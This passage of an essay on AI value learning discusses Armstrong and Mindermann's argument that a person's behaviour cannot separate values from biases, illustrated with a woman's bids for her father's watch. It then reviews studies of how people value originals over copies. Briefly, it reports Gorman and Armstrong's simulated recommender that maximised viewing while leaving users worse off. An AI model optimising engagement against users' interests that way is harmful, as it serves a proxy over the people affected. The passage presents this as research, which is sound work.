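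*K*(*p*, *R*) ≥ *K*(π) + *K*(*B* | π).

The degenerate pairs have a complexity of about *K*(π), so the reasonable pair is more complex than they are if *K*(*B* | π) is large.

The draft presents this as a theorem, but it assumes that *B* remains complex even for someone who knows π, which is most of what is in dispute. A NIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called a version of this assumption strong and unjustified, and suspected that they had picked one of its constants to make the proof work. The reviewer later found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. In the published version, the claim is a conjecture.

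### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepts Proposition 7 but finds the case for Conjecture 9 very weak. He also thinks that if the whole argument worked, it would defeat the most respectable use of Occam's razor, finding the laws of physics.

Physicists explain the events of the universe, *E*, as the result of applying laws *L* to initial conditions *C*, so that *L*(*C*) = *E*. This kind of explanation has degenerate versions too. In one, the universe began as an empty void, and its only law is that *E* then happens. In another, the initial conditions are simply *E*, and the laws do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation, by the same reasoning as in Proposition 7, but they would mislead anyone who relied on them. A scientist who believed in the void would have to say that events would have gone exactly as they did even if someone had posted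 the nuclear launch codes on the internet. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity can't guide physics.

Kokotajlo then proposes the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis, that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. Proposition 7 is compatible with this. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for Ben's policy applies his real planner to his real reward function, and every degenerate pair contains that program plus a few unnecessary lines. A search that started with the shortest programs would find the intended pair first.

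Chess programs show how this could happen. A list of the moves that a strong program would make in every possible position would be far too long to write out, but "look ahead and choose the move most likely to win" takes perhaps a page of code. The shortest way to specify the list is therefore to write the planner and the goal. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* makes the general point that a reward for an agent's existing behavior never needs a much longer description than the behavior itself, but that a real goal can have a far shorter description than either.

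He answers Armstrong and Mindermann's qualitative arguments by saying that the intended pair may be very complicated and still be the simplest generator of a complicated policy. The pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, even the shortest, which by definition is no more complex than the policy. He adds that although philosophers and economists have failed for years to find a simple account of human preferences, this doesn't show that none exists, since physicists haven't finished their work either.

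He doesn't believe his hypothesis and suspects that simplicity is insufficient, partly because a better theory of the mind may not divide it into a planner and a reward function. Such a theory may describe many components, and people would then have to debate which of them an assistant should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on.

### Where the disagreement ends

Several people, including Armstrong, replied to Kokotajlo. One commenter objected that prediction doesn't require decomposition, since a degenerate explanation predicts what a person will do as well as any other. Armstrong's *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar distinction between attributing preferences to people in order to predict them and doing so in order to satisfy those preferences. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want more than prediction, because they ask what would have happened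 in other circumstances and need the right laws to find out.

A better answer, I think, came from a commenter who compared the evidence in the two cases.

The same physical laws apply under many different conditions, so the history of the universe contains countless examples of what they do with different inputs. A person's policy shows what her planner does with only one reward function, which nobody sees directly. A planner invented to fit that reward function is therefore never tested on another, whereas a law invented to fit one falling stone will probably fail on the next.

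Armstrong also argued that the sign reversal remains a problem whichever pair is simplest, even if it is the intended one, because that pair's double negation is only a few symbols longer. Kokotajlo replied that one can add canceling reversals to any theory in any field, and that a search for the simplest theory excludes them because they make the theory longer. Strictly speaking he is right, since a pair that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. But changing the language can easily make a ten-bit difference. In a language whose basic command is "find the smallest" instead of "find the largest", the pair with the opposite reward could be shorter. A participant in a related discussion imagined a computer that stores positive numbers the way others store negative ones. A program that minimizes its score on this machine would activate the same wires as one that maximizes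 its score on an ordinary machine.

Excluding the three degenerate pairs by hand doesn't help much either. Armstrong grants that two bits of information would rule them out, but he expects other pairs, almost as bad, to fit whatever was added. By the time a programmer had excluded those too, she would in effect have specified the intended pair herself. In another exchange, a critic thought a few ordinary observations would mostly be enough to identify a person's reward function. For example, a man picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. This counts against any reward function that favors stabbing, but only if we assume he is at least roughly good at getting what he wants.

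Some bad pairs also look sensible. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a system that correctly infers that someone would rather drink less coffee, and that he drinks it only because of a limitation. Another system might infer that the same person wants heroin and avoids it by mistake, since after trying it he would behave like someone who wanted it. With suitable models of his errors, both accounts make the same predictions.

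One commenter proposed using what people say about their own failings as evidence. Someone who says she would be exercising if she were more rational seems to tell us about her planner as well as her policy. Armstrong replied that her remark is one more piece of behavior, and that a learner needs an assumption about when such remarks are true before it can use them. With such an assumption, simplicity becomes useful again. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, it is simpler to suppose that most displays of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

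On Conjecture 9 itself, neither man persuaded the other. Armstrong compared the pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two detailed pictures must be larger than a file that unpacks into only the first, unless the second picture largely follows from the first. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what is at issue, because on his hypothesis the facts about bias do follow from the policy. Armstrong conceded that this was possible, but said that nobody had found a simple way to derive them, which he counted as evidence that they do not follow.

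That evidence is weak. "Simple" here means that the program is short, not that it is quick or easy to find. A short program might recover the biases by testing vast numbers of candidate explanations, and no economist could have carried out such a search. Conjecture 9 therefore remains open. But Proposition 8 doesn't depend on it, and shows that a learner can't rely on simplicity alone to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

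### Two reasonable explanations of one refusal

Suppose Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true and everyone agrees on a language in which the intended pair is the shortest. Ana's assistant would still not know which pair is the intended one. Essentialist value and essentialist bias would each explain her refusal, and neither explanation is degenerate. In both, Ana wants to be on time, save money and feel comforted, and mostly acts sensibly to get these things. The facts that rule out the degenerate pairs (she wants something, she sometimes makes mistakes, and she isn't wrong about everything) are true in both.

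Kokotajlo gives an example in which one of two reasonable explanations does seem preferable because it is simpler. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, and he gives it conspicuously and to ineffective causes. Perhaps he does care, and a separate bias explains each of these facts. Or perhaps he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. The second explanation is much simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason.

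Each account can explain Ana's refusal with a single addition. The value account adds a term for provenance to her reward function, and the bias account adds a rule about provenance to her planner. Which addition is shorter may depend on how the programmer chose to describe the rest of Ana.

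## One preference for an original, explained as value and as bias

If we put prices on Ana's watch, we can write out the value account and the bias account in full and compare them. Suppose the watch goes missing during the move, and months later a single watch turns up at a sale of lost property. Ana bids 100 euros if the auctioneer says it is her father's, and 40 if he says it is the duplicate. She doesn't intend to resell it, and a test could detect that motive if she did.

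The sale is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them, because a lower bid risks losing it at a price below that value and a higher bid risks overpaying. An assistant that trusted Ana's judgment completely would conclude that the original is worth 60 euros more to her than the duplicate.

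### Three accounts of the same two bids

On account A, Ana's judgment deserves that trust. She values the watch's appearance and function at 40 euros and its provenance at 60, and she bids accordingly. On account B, she values only the appearance and function, and a bias adds 60 euros to her bid whenever she knows an object is the original. On account C, she values provenance at 120 euros, but a bias halves its effect on her bid, perhaps because she grew up in a family that laughed at sentimental people.

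| Account | Value of appearance and function | Value of provenance | Effect of the bias | Bid for the original | Bid for the duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | none | 100 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 0 | adds 60 to originals | 100 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 120 | halves the weight of provenance | 100 | 40 |

Any provenance value *v* fits Ana's bid of 100 if a bias contributes the remaining 60 − *v*. The value may lie between those in A and B, since a value of 30 and a bias of 30 would also produce that bid. It may also lie outside that range, as in C, because a bias can lower a bid and so hide some of the value. Even a *v* of −20 fits, in which case Ana would be better off without the reminder of her father, but a bias of 80 would still lead her to bid 100 for it.

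The figures are invented, but people report gaps of about this size. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine a machine that makes exact copies of objects. They combined each person's answers about an object's price, its personal appeal and whether it belonged in a museum into a score out of 100. Among Americans, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy scored 78.5 and its duplicate 28.6. A famous artist's painting scored 75.8 and its duplicate 38.5. Indian respondents scored the two sweaters much closer together (59.9 and 49.1), but the two groups did not differ significantly over a moon rock or a dinosaur bone.

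The researchers conclude that individualistic cultures place a greater value on objects connected with particular people, which sounds like account A. In the same article they attribute the Western taste for celebrities' belongings to "contagion biases", which sounds like account B, and the scores are compatible with both accounts.

### A bias that works like a value

Account B needs a planner that turns a reward function with no weight on provenance into the behavior of someone who cares about provenance. Let π\*<sub>*R*</sub> stand for the best policy under a reward function *R*. For any function *b* that assigns a number to each combination of state and action, define a planner

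*p*<sub>*b*</sub>(*R*) = π\*<sub>*R* + *b*</sub>.

This planner takes what Ana values, adds *b*, and plans perfectly for the sum. Now write *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> for her reward functions on the first two accounts, and let *b* be the difference *R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>, which is 60 where she gets the original and 0 elsewhere. Then

*p*<sub>*b*</sub>(*R*<sub>B</sub>) = π\*<sub>*R*<sub>B</sub> + (*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)</sub> = π\*<sub>*R*<sub>A</sub></sub>.

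So an Ana who has this bias and doesn't value provenance acts exactly as a rational Ana who values it would. Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss this planner, but it is a direct application of their Theorem 1, by which, for any reward function, there is a planner that turns it into Ana's policy.

The planner *p*<sub>*b*</sub> is more plausible than the indifferent planner of their proof because it responds to what Ana wants. If she stopped caring much about telling the time, so that appearance and function were worth only 15 euros to her, *p*<sub>*b*</sub> would bid 75 for the original and 15 for the duplicate. The indifferent planner would still bid 100 and 40.

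Nothing in the equation depends on how actions change situations, so accounts A and B predict the same choices in every environment, provided that ties are resolved the same way. Suppose the house is on fire and Ana can save either her father's watch or a camera worth 70 euros to her. On account A she saves the watch because 100 is more than 70, and on account B because 40 plus 60 is more than 70. An experimenter could design further environments for her, as Amin and Singh recommend for rational agents, but the two accounts would predict the same choice in each.

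This ambiguity is more harmful than the one about bonuses for entering and leaving a state, because those bonuses, as Rawat and Rust explain, leave a person's best policy unchanged. *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> have different best policies, and Ana's behavior is the same under both only because a difference in the planner offsets the difference in reward.

Economists similarly distinguish *decision utility*, which is what a person's choices appear to maximize (here *R* + *b*), from *experienced utility*, which is what she gets out of the result (here *R*). Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon (2012) write in *A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance* that most behavioral models in economics rest on a difference between the two. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) give a counterpart to Theorem 1, and they too call its mathematics trivial.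 Their result is that any combination of observed choices and claims about what makes a person better off is consistent with her being fully rational.

Ana's behavior can't show whether a bias that imitates a value in every possible situation is itself a value. That depends on which dispositions we count as values. Counting such a bias as a value is reasonable, but if someone's bids followed whatever number she had just heard, and kept doing so after every warning and explanation, we would also have to say that she valued the match between her bids and those numbers.

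Kőszegi and Rabin admit in a footnote that it may be hard to say what "making a mistake" means. Suppose Ana is offered both watches and picks the original. No data could show whether she would have been happier picking the duplicate from the same pair. They don't think this matters much for welfare economics, because one can still ask whether she would be better off if only the duplicate were on offer. That question is closer to the assistant's problem, since the assistant may choose on her behalf.

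### Why the odds never move

Let *D* be any record of what Ana has done, however long. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(A | *D*) / *P*(B | *D*) = [*P*(*D* | A) / *P*(*D* | B)] × [*P*(A) / *P*(B)].

The first square brackets contain the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A predicts the record than B does. Both accounts produce the same policy in every environment, so they assign the same probability to any given record, and the ratio is 1. An assistant that starts with odds of 7 to 3 in favor of A will still have those odds after watching a thousand auctions. Random errors in Ana's bidding don't change this if they too depend only on the sum *R* + *b*.

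Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, restate the information argument in terms of entropy, *H*, the amount of uncertainty about something:

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π).

If A and B were the only candidates and equally likely, an assistant that knew Ana's whole policy would still need one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, to tell which was correct. Normative assumptions would supply that bit, and Gorman and Armstrong compare them to the labeled examples a programmer gives a learning program.

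The assistant might get its starting odds from other people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions earlier work in which a program learned how agents behave from cases where their reward functions were already known. This would help with Ana if somebody had a list of heirloom owners and what provenance was really worth to each of them. But whoever compiled the list would already have had to decide whether each owner's preference reflected value or bias.

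Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a closely related result about users of AI systems. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among options that work like slot machines and learns from what she thinks she has won. If a bias makes her mistake a quarter of her wins for losses, a machine that pays out 80 percent of the time will seem to pay out 60 percent. An unbiased user whose machines are that much worse will behave the same way, so an observer who sees only the choices has no reason to revise its initial odds that the user is biased. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, statistical classifiers designed to identify the biased users were right half the time, no better than guessing.

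In that model, the bias makes the user's choices look like unbiased choices in a world with different payouts, so an observer who could see the machines' real payouts would soon identify the biased user. Ana's case is harder because her bias makes her choices look like those of someone with a different reward function, and her assistant has no record of what the watch was really worth to her.

Biechy and colleagues also let the observer interfere by making a machine pay nothing for a while. This exposes a user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad news about a machine she trusts and keeps playing it long after an unbiased user would have left. In their simulations, sixteen forced failures in a row separated the two kinds of user almost completely. But forced failures don't expose a user who only overlooks some of her wins, because she sees them just as an unbiased user does. Staging events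 wouldn't expose the bias in *p*<sub>*b*</sub> either, because it adds 60 euros whatever has happened before. A and B would predict the same response from Ana in any situation the assistant staged.

### What a wrong guess costs

Now return to the decision before the move, and suppose that keeping the original costs 30 euros more than substituting the duplicate. On account A, keeping it leaves Ana with 100 − 30 = 70 euros' worth, against 40 for the duplicate. On account B the original is worth only 40 to her, so keeping it leaves 10. On account C it is worth 160, so keeping it leaves 130. The regret of each choice is how far it falls short of the better one:

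| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Substitute the duplicate | 30 | 0 | 90 |

Suppose the assistant considers only A and B, and let *q* be the probability it gives to A. Substituting has an expected regret of 30*q* and keeping has an expected regret of 30(1 − *q*), so keeping is better when *q* exceeds one half. More generally, if keeping the original costs *c* euros extra, with *c* below 60, keeping is better when 60*q* exceeds *c*. So *q* must exceed 10 percent if the extra cost is 6 euros, and 90 percent if it is 54 euros. The assistant can learn the 60 from Ana's bids and *c* from the shipping company, but it cannot learn *q* from her behavior.

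Account C makes keeping more attractive. Even if the assistant ruled out A, a probability of C above one quarter would justify keeping, because the expected value of provenance would then exceed 30 euros.

An assistant could avoid choosing probabilities by picking the action with the smallest worst-case regret. With only A and B on the list, the two actions tie at 30. Adding C breaks the tie in favor of keeping, because the worst-case regret is still 30 for keeping but 90 for substituting. But a fourth account, in which provenance is worth −60 to Ana and a bias adds 120, would raise the figure for keeping to 90 and restore the tie. So the worst case depends on which accounts are on the list, and all of them fit her bids.

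Because substitution is irreversible, the assistant has a good reason to keep the watch for now if it expects to learn something in the meantime. But more observations of Ana's choices won't change *q*, so waiting for them would only postpone the same decision.

Ana could even be perfectly rational and still not be harmed by substitution. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a person's well-being can depend on the options she had as well as on what she chose. Someone who shares whenever she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt, in which case she might be happier without the opportunity. Ana might bid 100 euros because letting her father's watch go would feel like a betrayal. If a shipping company lost the watch and sent the duplicate without asking her, she would have betrayed nobody, and the duplicate might do just as well. Asking her whether she would like other people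 to make such decisions for her wouldn't show whether substitution harms her, since agreeing might feel like a betrayal too.

Someone who wants to sell Ana the watch doesn't need to separate *R* from *b*, because their sum predicts what she will pay. Gorman and Armstrong simulate a similar situation with a system that recommends one video a day. Each simulated user has five preferences, for things like genre and storyline, and five irrational weaknesses, for things like cliff-hangers. A video that matches either is more likely to keep the user watching to the end, and the formula for that likelihood treats both kinds of match identically. A system given both sets of features and designed only to keep users watching succeeded about 77 percent of the time, but it left them worse off than if they had done something else (an average reward of about −2.4). A system that picked the video each user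 would like best kept them watching only 46 percent of the time, but gave them an average reward of about +3. The second system could pick videos this way because the researchers had specified which features were preferences.

### Armstrong's chocolate auction

Ana's bids follow a toy model that Armstrong used to illustrate the argument of *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. In the model, a woman bids for chocolate in a second-price auction. She appears to value milk chocolate at 40 euros and dark chocolate at 30. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0, which raises or lowers her bid by 10 euros, respectively.

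| | Auctioneer mentions 60 | Auctioneer mentions 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk chocolate | 50 | 30 |
| Dark chocolate | 40 | 20 |

The effect of the number could be *anchoring*, a bias in which an irrelevant figure pulls people's estimates toward it. Or she may enjoy naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, and value that at 10 euros.

Her higher bid for the milk chocolate has three possible explanations. She may prefer milk chocolate. She may instead value the dark at 40 euros and the milk at 30, but be biased by the auctioneer's description of the milk as "sweet" and the dark as "sour". If the pleasant word adds 10 euros to her bid and the unpleasant one takes 10 off, she will bid as if she preferred milk. Or the words may change her bids by changing how much she enjoys each chocolate.

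Two explanations of the number and three of the gap make six planner-reward pairs, all of which produce the four bids in the table. If the pairs are equally likely, identifying the right one takes another log<sub>2</sub> 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information (Armstrong gives roughly 2.5). If a friend wants to give her chocolate in a plain wrapper with no description, two of the six pairs favor milk and four favor dark.

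Armstrong considers experiments that might narrow the list. The auctioneer could call the dark chocolate "savory" instead of "sour", or let the woman choose the number herself. If she knows that numbers mislead her, she might choose the price she would have bid anyway, while somebody who enjoyed matching numbers might choose differently. But even if she chooses that price, a learner can still treat her as fully rational by adding another term to her reward function for naming her true valuation when asked.

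Armstrong argues that the extra term looks contrived to us only because we already assume a good deal about people, for example that they want more money and are fairly good at getting it, and that they either know about anchoring or think the number is irrelevant. He thinks these assumptions are true, but a program has to get them from somewhere other than the bids. Likewise, the word "savory" is a useful test only for someone who knows that it sounds better than "sour".

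### Number, manners and taste

In practice hardly anyone believes that bidders enjoy matching numbers. Armstrong's *Three anchorings* uses this kind of agreement to compare three situations in which one detail changes what people pay for chocolates:

- People first think about the last two digits of their social security number, and those with higher digits then offer more. Almost everyone calls this a bias.
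- One seller is polite and another is very rude, and people offer the rude one less. (Armstrong predicts this without having run the experiment.) He expects disagreement here. Rudeness doesn't affect the chocolates, but there are arguments for taking it into account in a social situation.
- One batch is delicious and the other disgusting. Almost nobody would call it a bias to pay more for the delicious one.

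Bids alone don't show whether a preference is a value or a bias. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, a person watches a film scene and then offers either £1 or £3 for a chocolate bar. In one version a character spins a wheel that stops at £0.01 or £100, and in the other the scene reveals whether the bar contains nuts. The bids are the same in both versions. Armstrong says that calling the first effect a bias and the second a taste requires a further assumption.

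Even the clearest case, anchoring, is less certain than it looks. *Reference Points as Information* (Dean, Enke and colleagues, 2026) models people who are unsure how much they value something but can tell whether it is better or worse than some reference point. People who use this comparison correctly can show many familiar anomalies, including "coherent arbitrariness", in which valuations start from an arbitrary anchor and then stay consistent with one another. On this account, at least some of what looks like anchoring comes from sensible reasoning under uncertainty, and people need not enjoy giving numbers that match the anchor.

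Provenance seems similar to the case of the rude seller, which is itself a case of provenance because the two boxes of chocolates could be identical except for how they reached the buyer. The comparison isn't perfect, because a buyer may dislike the encounter itself or want to discourage rudeness, and Ana's refusal needs no such motive. But in both cases, a true fact about the object's past changes the price without making any difference to the object's present properties. People will see a bias if they think only the chocolate should matter, but may not if they think its history can matter too.

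Provenance resembles taste in that Ana would give it as a reason. She would mention her father if someone asked why she wanted the watch, just as a buyer would mention the flavor of the chocolates, whereas few people would offer their social security number as a reason. But provenance resembles the social security number in that it makes no difference Ana can detect. She couldn't pick out her father's watch, whereas the buyer can taste the flavor of the chocolate.

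The same uncertainty applies to ordinary chocolate. In one of the three studies in *Disambiguating authenticity* (O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács, 2017), 96 people from a university considered real chocolates whose descriptions suggested different kinds of authenticity, such as the use of the appropriate techniques and ingredients. Across the three studies, each kind of authenticity made products more appealing and valuable to people, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A buyer who pays more for such a chocolate may care how it is made, or the description may have influenced her as "sweet" influenced Armstrong's bidder.

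Kőszegi and Rabin's longer treatment, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), gives a clear example of bias. Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads six times in a row bets on tails, although a bet on heads would give her a better chance of the prize. Kőszegi and Rabin find it far more plausible that she falls for the *gambler's fallacy*, believing that tails is due, than that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads. Recognizing the mistake also reveals other preferences. If she asks to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she probably prefers blueberries, because she is reserving them for the result she expects.

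This inference assumes only that her liking for money doesn't depend on how a coin lands, an assumption they call "painfully reasonable". The corresponding assumption about Ana would be that her liking for a watch doesn't depend on who wore it. Someone who assumed this could immediately classify the extra 60 euros as a bias, but the assistant still needs to find out whether the assumption is true.

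Even if we agree that some of the 60 euros was bias, we still don't know how much. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this problem about anchoring, where knowing that the bias exists doesn't explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, or how to measure it in one person. If bias accounts for 20 of Ana's 60 euros, provenance is worth 40 to her and the assistant should pay the extra 30 to keep the watch. But if bias accounts for 40, provenance is worth 20 and the assistant should substitute the duplicate.

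## What experiments with originals and copies can separate

Ana may be paying her extra 60 euros for a watch that touched her father's wrist, for one that he chose and owned, or for one that was in the house when she was a child. These explanations predict different bids in some situations, so an experiment can tell them apart. Suppose her father bought two identical watches and never took the second out of its box. If Ana bids 100 euros for the one he wore and 60 for the other, 40 of the extra 60 euros depend on his having worn the watch.

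More generally, let *x* stand for the facts about an object's past that an experimenter can vary, and *g*(*x*) for the amount they add to a bid. This amount is a sum,

*g*(*x*) = *v*(*x*) + *b*(*x*),

where *v* comes from the reward function and *b* from the planner. An experimenter can measure *g* for as many different pasts as she likes, and each measurement rules out some explanations. But as with Ana's 60 euros, any split between *v* and *b* fits whatever she measures. So experiments can separate explanations that predict different choices, but they can't separate a value from a bias that predicts the same ones. Psychologists have run a good many experiments on originals, and getting from their results to a verdict of value or bias always takes a further premise.

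### Children and the copying machine

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) looked for the origins of the preference in children aged 3 to 6. The children watched a scientific-looking machine that appeared to copy any object. It was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped a matching object into it. The object to copy was either a favorite toy or an *attachment object*, the soft toy or blanket that the child slept with every night.

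Children were less willing to accept a copy in place of an attachment object than in place of a favorite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let a machine copy their attachment object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

This weakens the explanation that children love a blanket only for its softness or smell, since a good copy would have those too. The comparison with ordinary toys also suggests that the children weren't simply suspicious of the machine, but it doesn't quite rule suspicion out. A child who thinks there is a small chance that the machine will ruin things might risk a toy truck but not her blanket.

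The second study has a better control. Six-year-olds saw a metal goblet go into the machine. The researchers told some children it was special because it was made of a precious metal, and others that it had once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. Children thought the copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but the Queen's goblet was worth more than its copy. So they trusted the machine to reproduce silver, and the difference between the two goblets must come from what they had heard about the Queen. It is less clear how they felt about her goblet, because a six-year-old can know that grown-ups pay a lot for royal belongings without wanting one.

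Hood and Bloom call the preference a "bias", but in psychology the word often means only a consistent leaning in one direction. We can conclude that the children were making a mistake only if we also assume that a child has no reason to want a particular blanket when she can have another with all the same perceptible properties. Concluding that they valued the original requires a different assumption, that a child wants *that* blanket and not something she thinks only that blanket can give her.

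### What the children may have thought the copies lacked

The second of these premises is doubtful, because the children may not have believed that the copies were perfect. The researchers knew that the two objects matched, but a child could see only that they looked the same, and she may have thought that the machine left out something invisible.

A later experiment suggests that many children do think this about living things. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), researchers appeared to duplicate a hamster and asked children which traits the two shared. According to Scientific American, most children thought the copy had the original's physical traits, such as a broken tooth, but about half thought it would not have the original's memories. When the researchers introduced the original by name, about 70 percent doubted that the copy had its mental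 traits.

Unlike a blanket, a teddy bear may seem to a child to have a mind, as a hamster does. In *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached to them*, Gjersoe, Hall and Hood found that the toys children credit with minds are the ones they love, which are also the ones they are least willing to exchange. Suppose a girl believes that her bear remembers her and that the copying machine doesn't copy memories. As far as she can tell, the experimenter is offering her a stranger who looks like her friend. She may care only about the friendship, in which case her refusal is a sensible decision based on a false belief.

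The silver goblet can't be used to answer this objection, because no one expects a goblet to have memories. But the objection doesn't show that the children were merely mistaken, since a girl who stopped believing in her bear's memories might still want the same bear. To find out whether she would, an experimenter would have to change that belief and nothing else, which is difficult with a four-year-old.

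Ordinary life provides even weaker evidence. The University of Bristol describes a girl, Laurel, who lost a toy mouse in a park. Someone knitted her a replacement from a photograph, and she was delighted with it but never became as attached to it as she had been to the original. However, Laurel had spotted the difference, so her story concerns an imperfect copy.

### Celebrity possessions

In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared three explanations of why someone would buy a film star's sweater. One is *association*, meaning that the sweater reminds the buyer of the star. Another is *market demand*, the expectation that other people would pay for it. The third is *contagion*, the belief that the sweater contains some remnant of the star.

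In the first experiment, people named someone they considered very moral, very immoral or a mixture of the two. Some were asked to name a celebrity and others a person they knew. They then rated how much they would like to own a sweater, a wristwatch and a pair of gloves that had belonged to this person. The analysis included 217 people.

*Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, a plan by Chan, Jin and colleagues for repeating the study, calculates the size of each effect from the published statistics. The owner's morality accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how much people valued the objects, and fame for about 5 percent. Fame accounted for 61 percent of the variation in whether people thought others would pay for the objects, but had no reported overall effect on their own desire for physical contact. Morality accounted for 39 percent of the variation in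 desire for contact and had no reported overall effect on perceived demand. Since morality mattered more than fame for what people wanted to own, the pattern seems to favor contagion over resale.

However, the researchers measured the desire for contact by asking participants how much they would like to hug the person or shake their hand, and how much they would like to hold the object. Most of us would rather hug people we admire than people we despise, even if we don't believe that people leave traces of themselves in their belongings. The experiment therefore weakens the idea that resale explains everything, but it can't distinguish a belief in contagion from affection.

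In the second experiment, 455 people imagined that a sweater belonging to a celebrity they admired or despised was for sale on eBay. They rated how willing they would be to buy it compared with an identical used sweater that had no famous owner. Then they read one more fact and rated their willingness again. The fact might concern contact (it was one of the celebrity's favorite sweaters, or the celebrity never opened the box) or demand (many people want the celebrity's things, or very few do).

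People were more willing to buy an admired celebrity's favorite sweater than the one still in its box, and this difference accounted for 13 percent of the variation in willingness to buy. With despised celebrities, people were less willing to buy the favorite sweater, but the difference accounted for only 2 percent of the variation and could easily have been due to chance. High demand made people more willing to buy in both cases, accounting for 6 percent of the variation with admired celebrities and 16 percent with despised ones.

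These results support contact and resale as causes of the preference. But calling the sweater "one of their favorite sweaters" also implies that the celebrity liked it, and an admirer may want something she chose over the rest of her wardrobe. Even if contact explained the whole difference, it would show a bias only if we assumed that people want contact because they think something of the star remains in the wool, and that nothing does. It would show a value if we assumed that people simply want to own what she wore.

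### The unfinished replication

It is unclear how much to rely on the 2011 study. Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication, and they estimate that reliably detecting the smallest of its key effects would take 344 people. The study's first experiment included 217 people in its analysis, and only about half of the 455 people in the second read a statement about contact. Chan and colleagues plan to test 1,200 people. They will count the replication as successful if both experiments have results in the original direction, mixed if only one does, and failed if neither does.

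Chambers (2025), in *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*, announced that Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect the data, had accepted the plan in May 2025. No data existed then, and the results do not appear to be out yet. Until they are, the original study gives good reason to take contact seriously as a possible cause, but it does not reliably show how much contact matters.

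The replication leaves out a third experiment, which tried to activate the idea of contagion without participants noticing. Chan and colleagues point out that its effects were much weaker and that experiments of this general type have replicated very badly. They have also added a question about how much participants would like to meet the celebrity on a video call, which can't transfer any physical remnant to a sweater. If wanting a video call correlates with wanting the sweater as strongly as wanting a handshake does, the handshake question was probably measuring how much people liked the celebrity.

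### Three estate auctions and a sterilized sweater

Bidders at auctions spend money, unlike people in experiments like these. In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom (2014) used the sale prices of objects from the estates of John F. Kennedy, Marilyn Monroe and the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* reports 1,297 objects connected with Kennedy, 288 with Monroe and 489 with Madoff.

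Auction houses don't usually know how often an owner touched an object. The researchers therefore asked three people who didn't know the hypothesis to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 8, how much contact each object had had with its owner. A fork would score high and a wall decoration low. They then compared these ratings with how far each sale price was above or below the auction house's estimate. Kennedy's and Monroe's things tended to sell for more relative to their estimates when the expected contact was greater. Madoff's things showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Among objects that sold for more than $10,000, mostly jewelry, expected contact made no difference.

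In domain-b's *Celebrity touch raises auction prices* (2014), Newman says this pattern reflects "a deeper belief in contagion", not just collectors thinking that an often-touched object has a stronger association with its owner.

The prices alone don't support that, because they don't show what bidders believe. The objects Kennedy touched often were also the ones he used often, and a bidder who wants something from his daily life will prefer a fork to a wall decoration whether or not she believes in essences. The auctions do support the view that closeness to the owner affects prices, and they weaken the view that bidders pay a fixed premium for a famous name.

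The follow-up experiment comes closer to doing so. Newman and Bloom asked 435 people how much they would bid for a sweater that had belonged to a celebrity they admired or one they despised. Some of them learned that a professional had sterilized the sweater, some that other people had handled it on its way to the auction house, and some that they could never resell it. Smithsonian magazine gives the changes in price compared with an untreated sweater:

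| | Admired celebrity | Despised celebrity |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilized | 14.5 percent lower | 17.2 percent higher |
| Handled by others in transit | almost no change | 9.4 percent higher |
| Resale forbidden | 8.9 percent lower | a similar fall |

People paid less for the admired celebrity's sweater after it was sterilized, but more for the despised celebrity's. If they thought the treatment had damaged the sweaters, both prices should have fallen. Resale can't explain the whole pattern either, because a resale ban lowered both prices. Most likely, sterilizing removes something that people want from an admired owner and don't want from a despised one.

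What a wearer leaves on a sweater need not be magical. A worn sweater contains hair, sweat and skin cells, and sterilizing it destroys or alters some of them. A collector who wants Marilyn Monroe's skin cells has an unusual taste, but no false belief about the sweater. The fall in price after sterilization suggests that physical contact matters to buyers. It shows a bias only if we add that caring about contact rests on a false belief, or that contact is not the kind of thing a person can value. Neither premise is absurd, but buyers' bids cannot establish either one.

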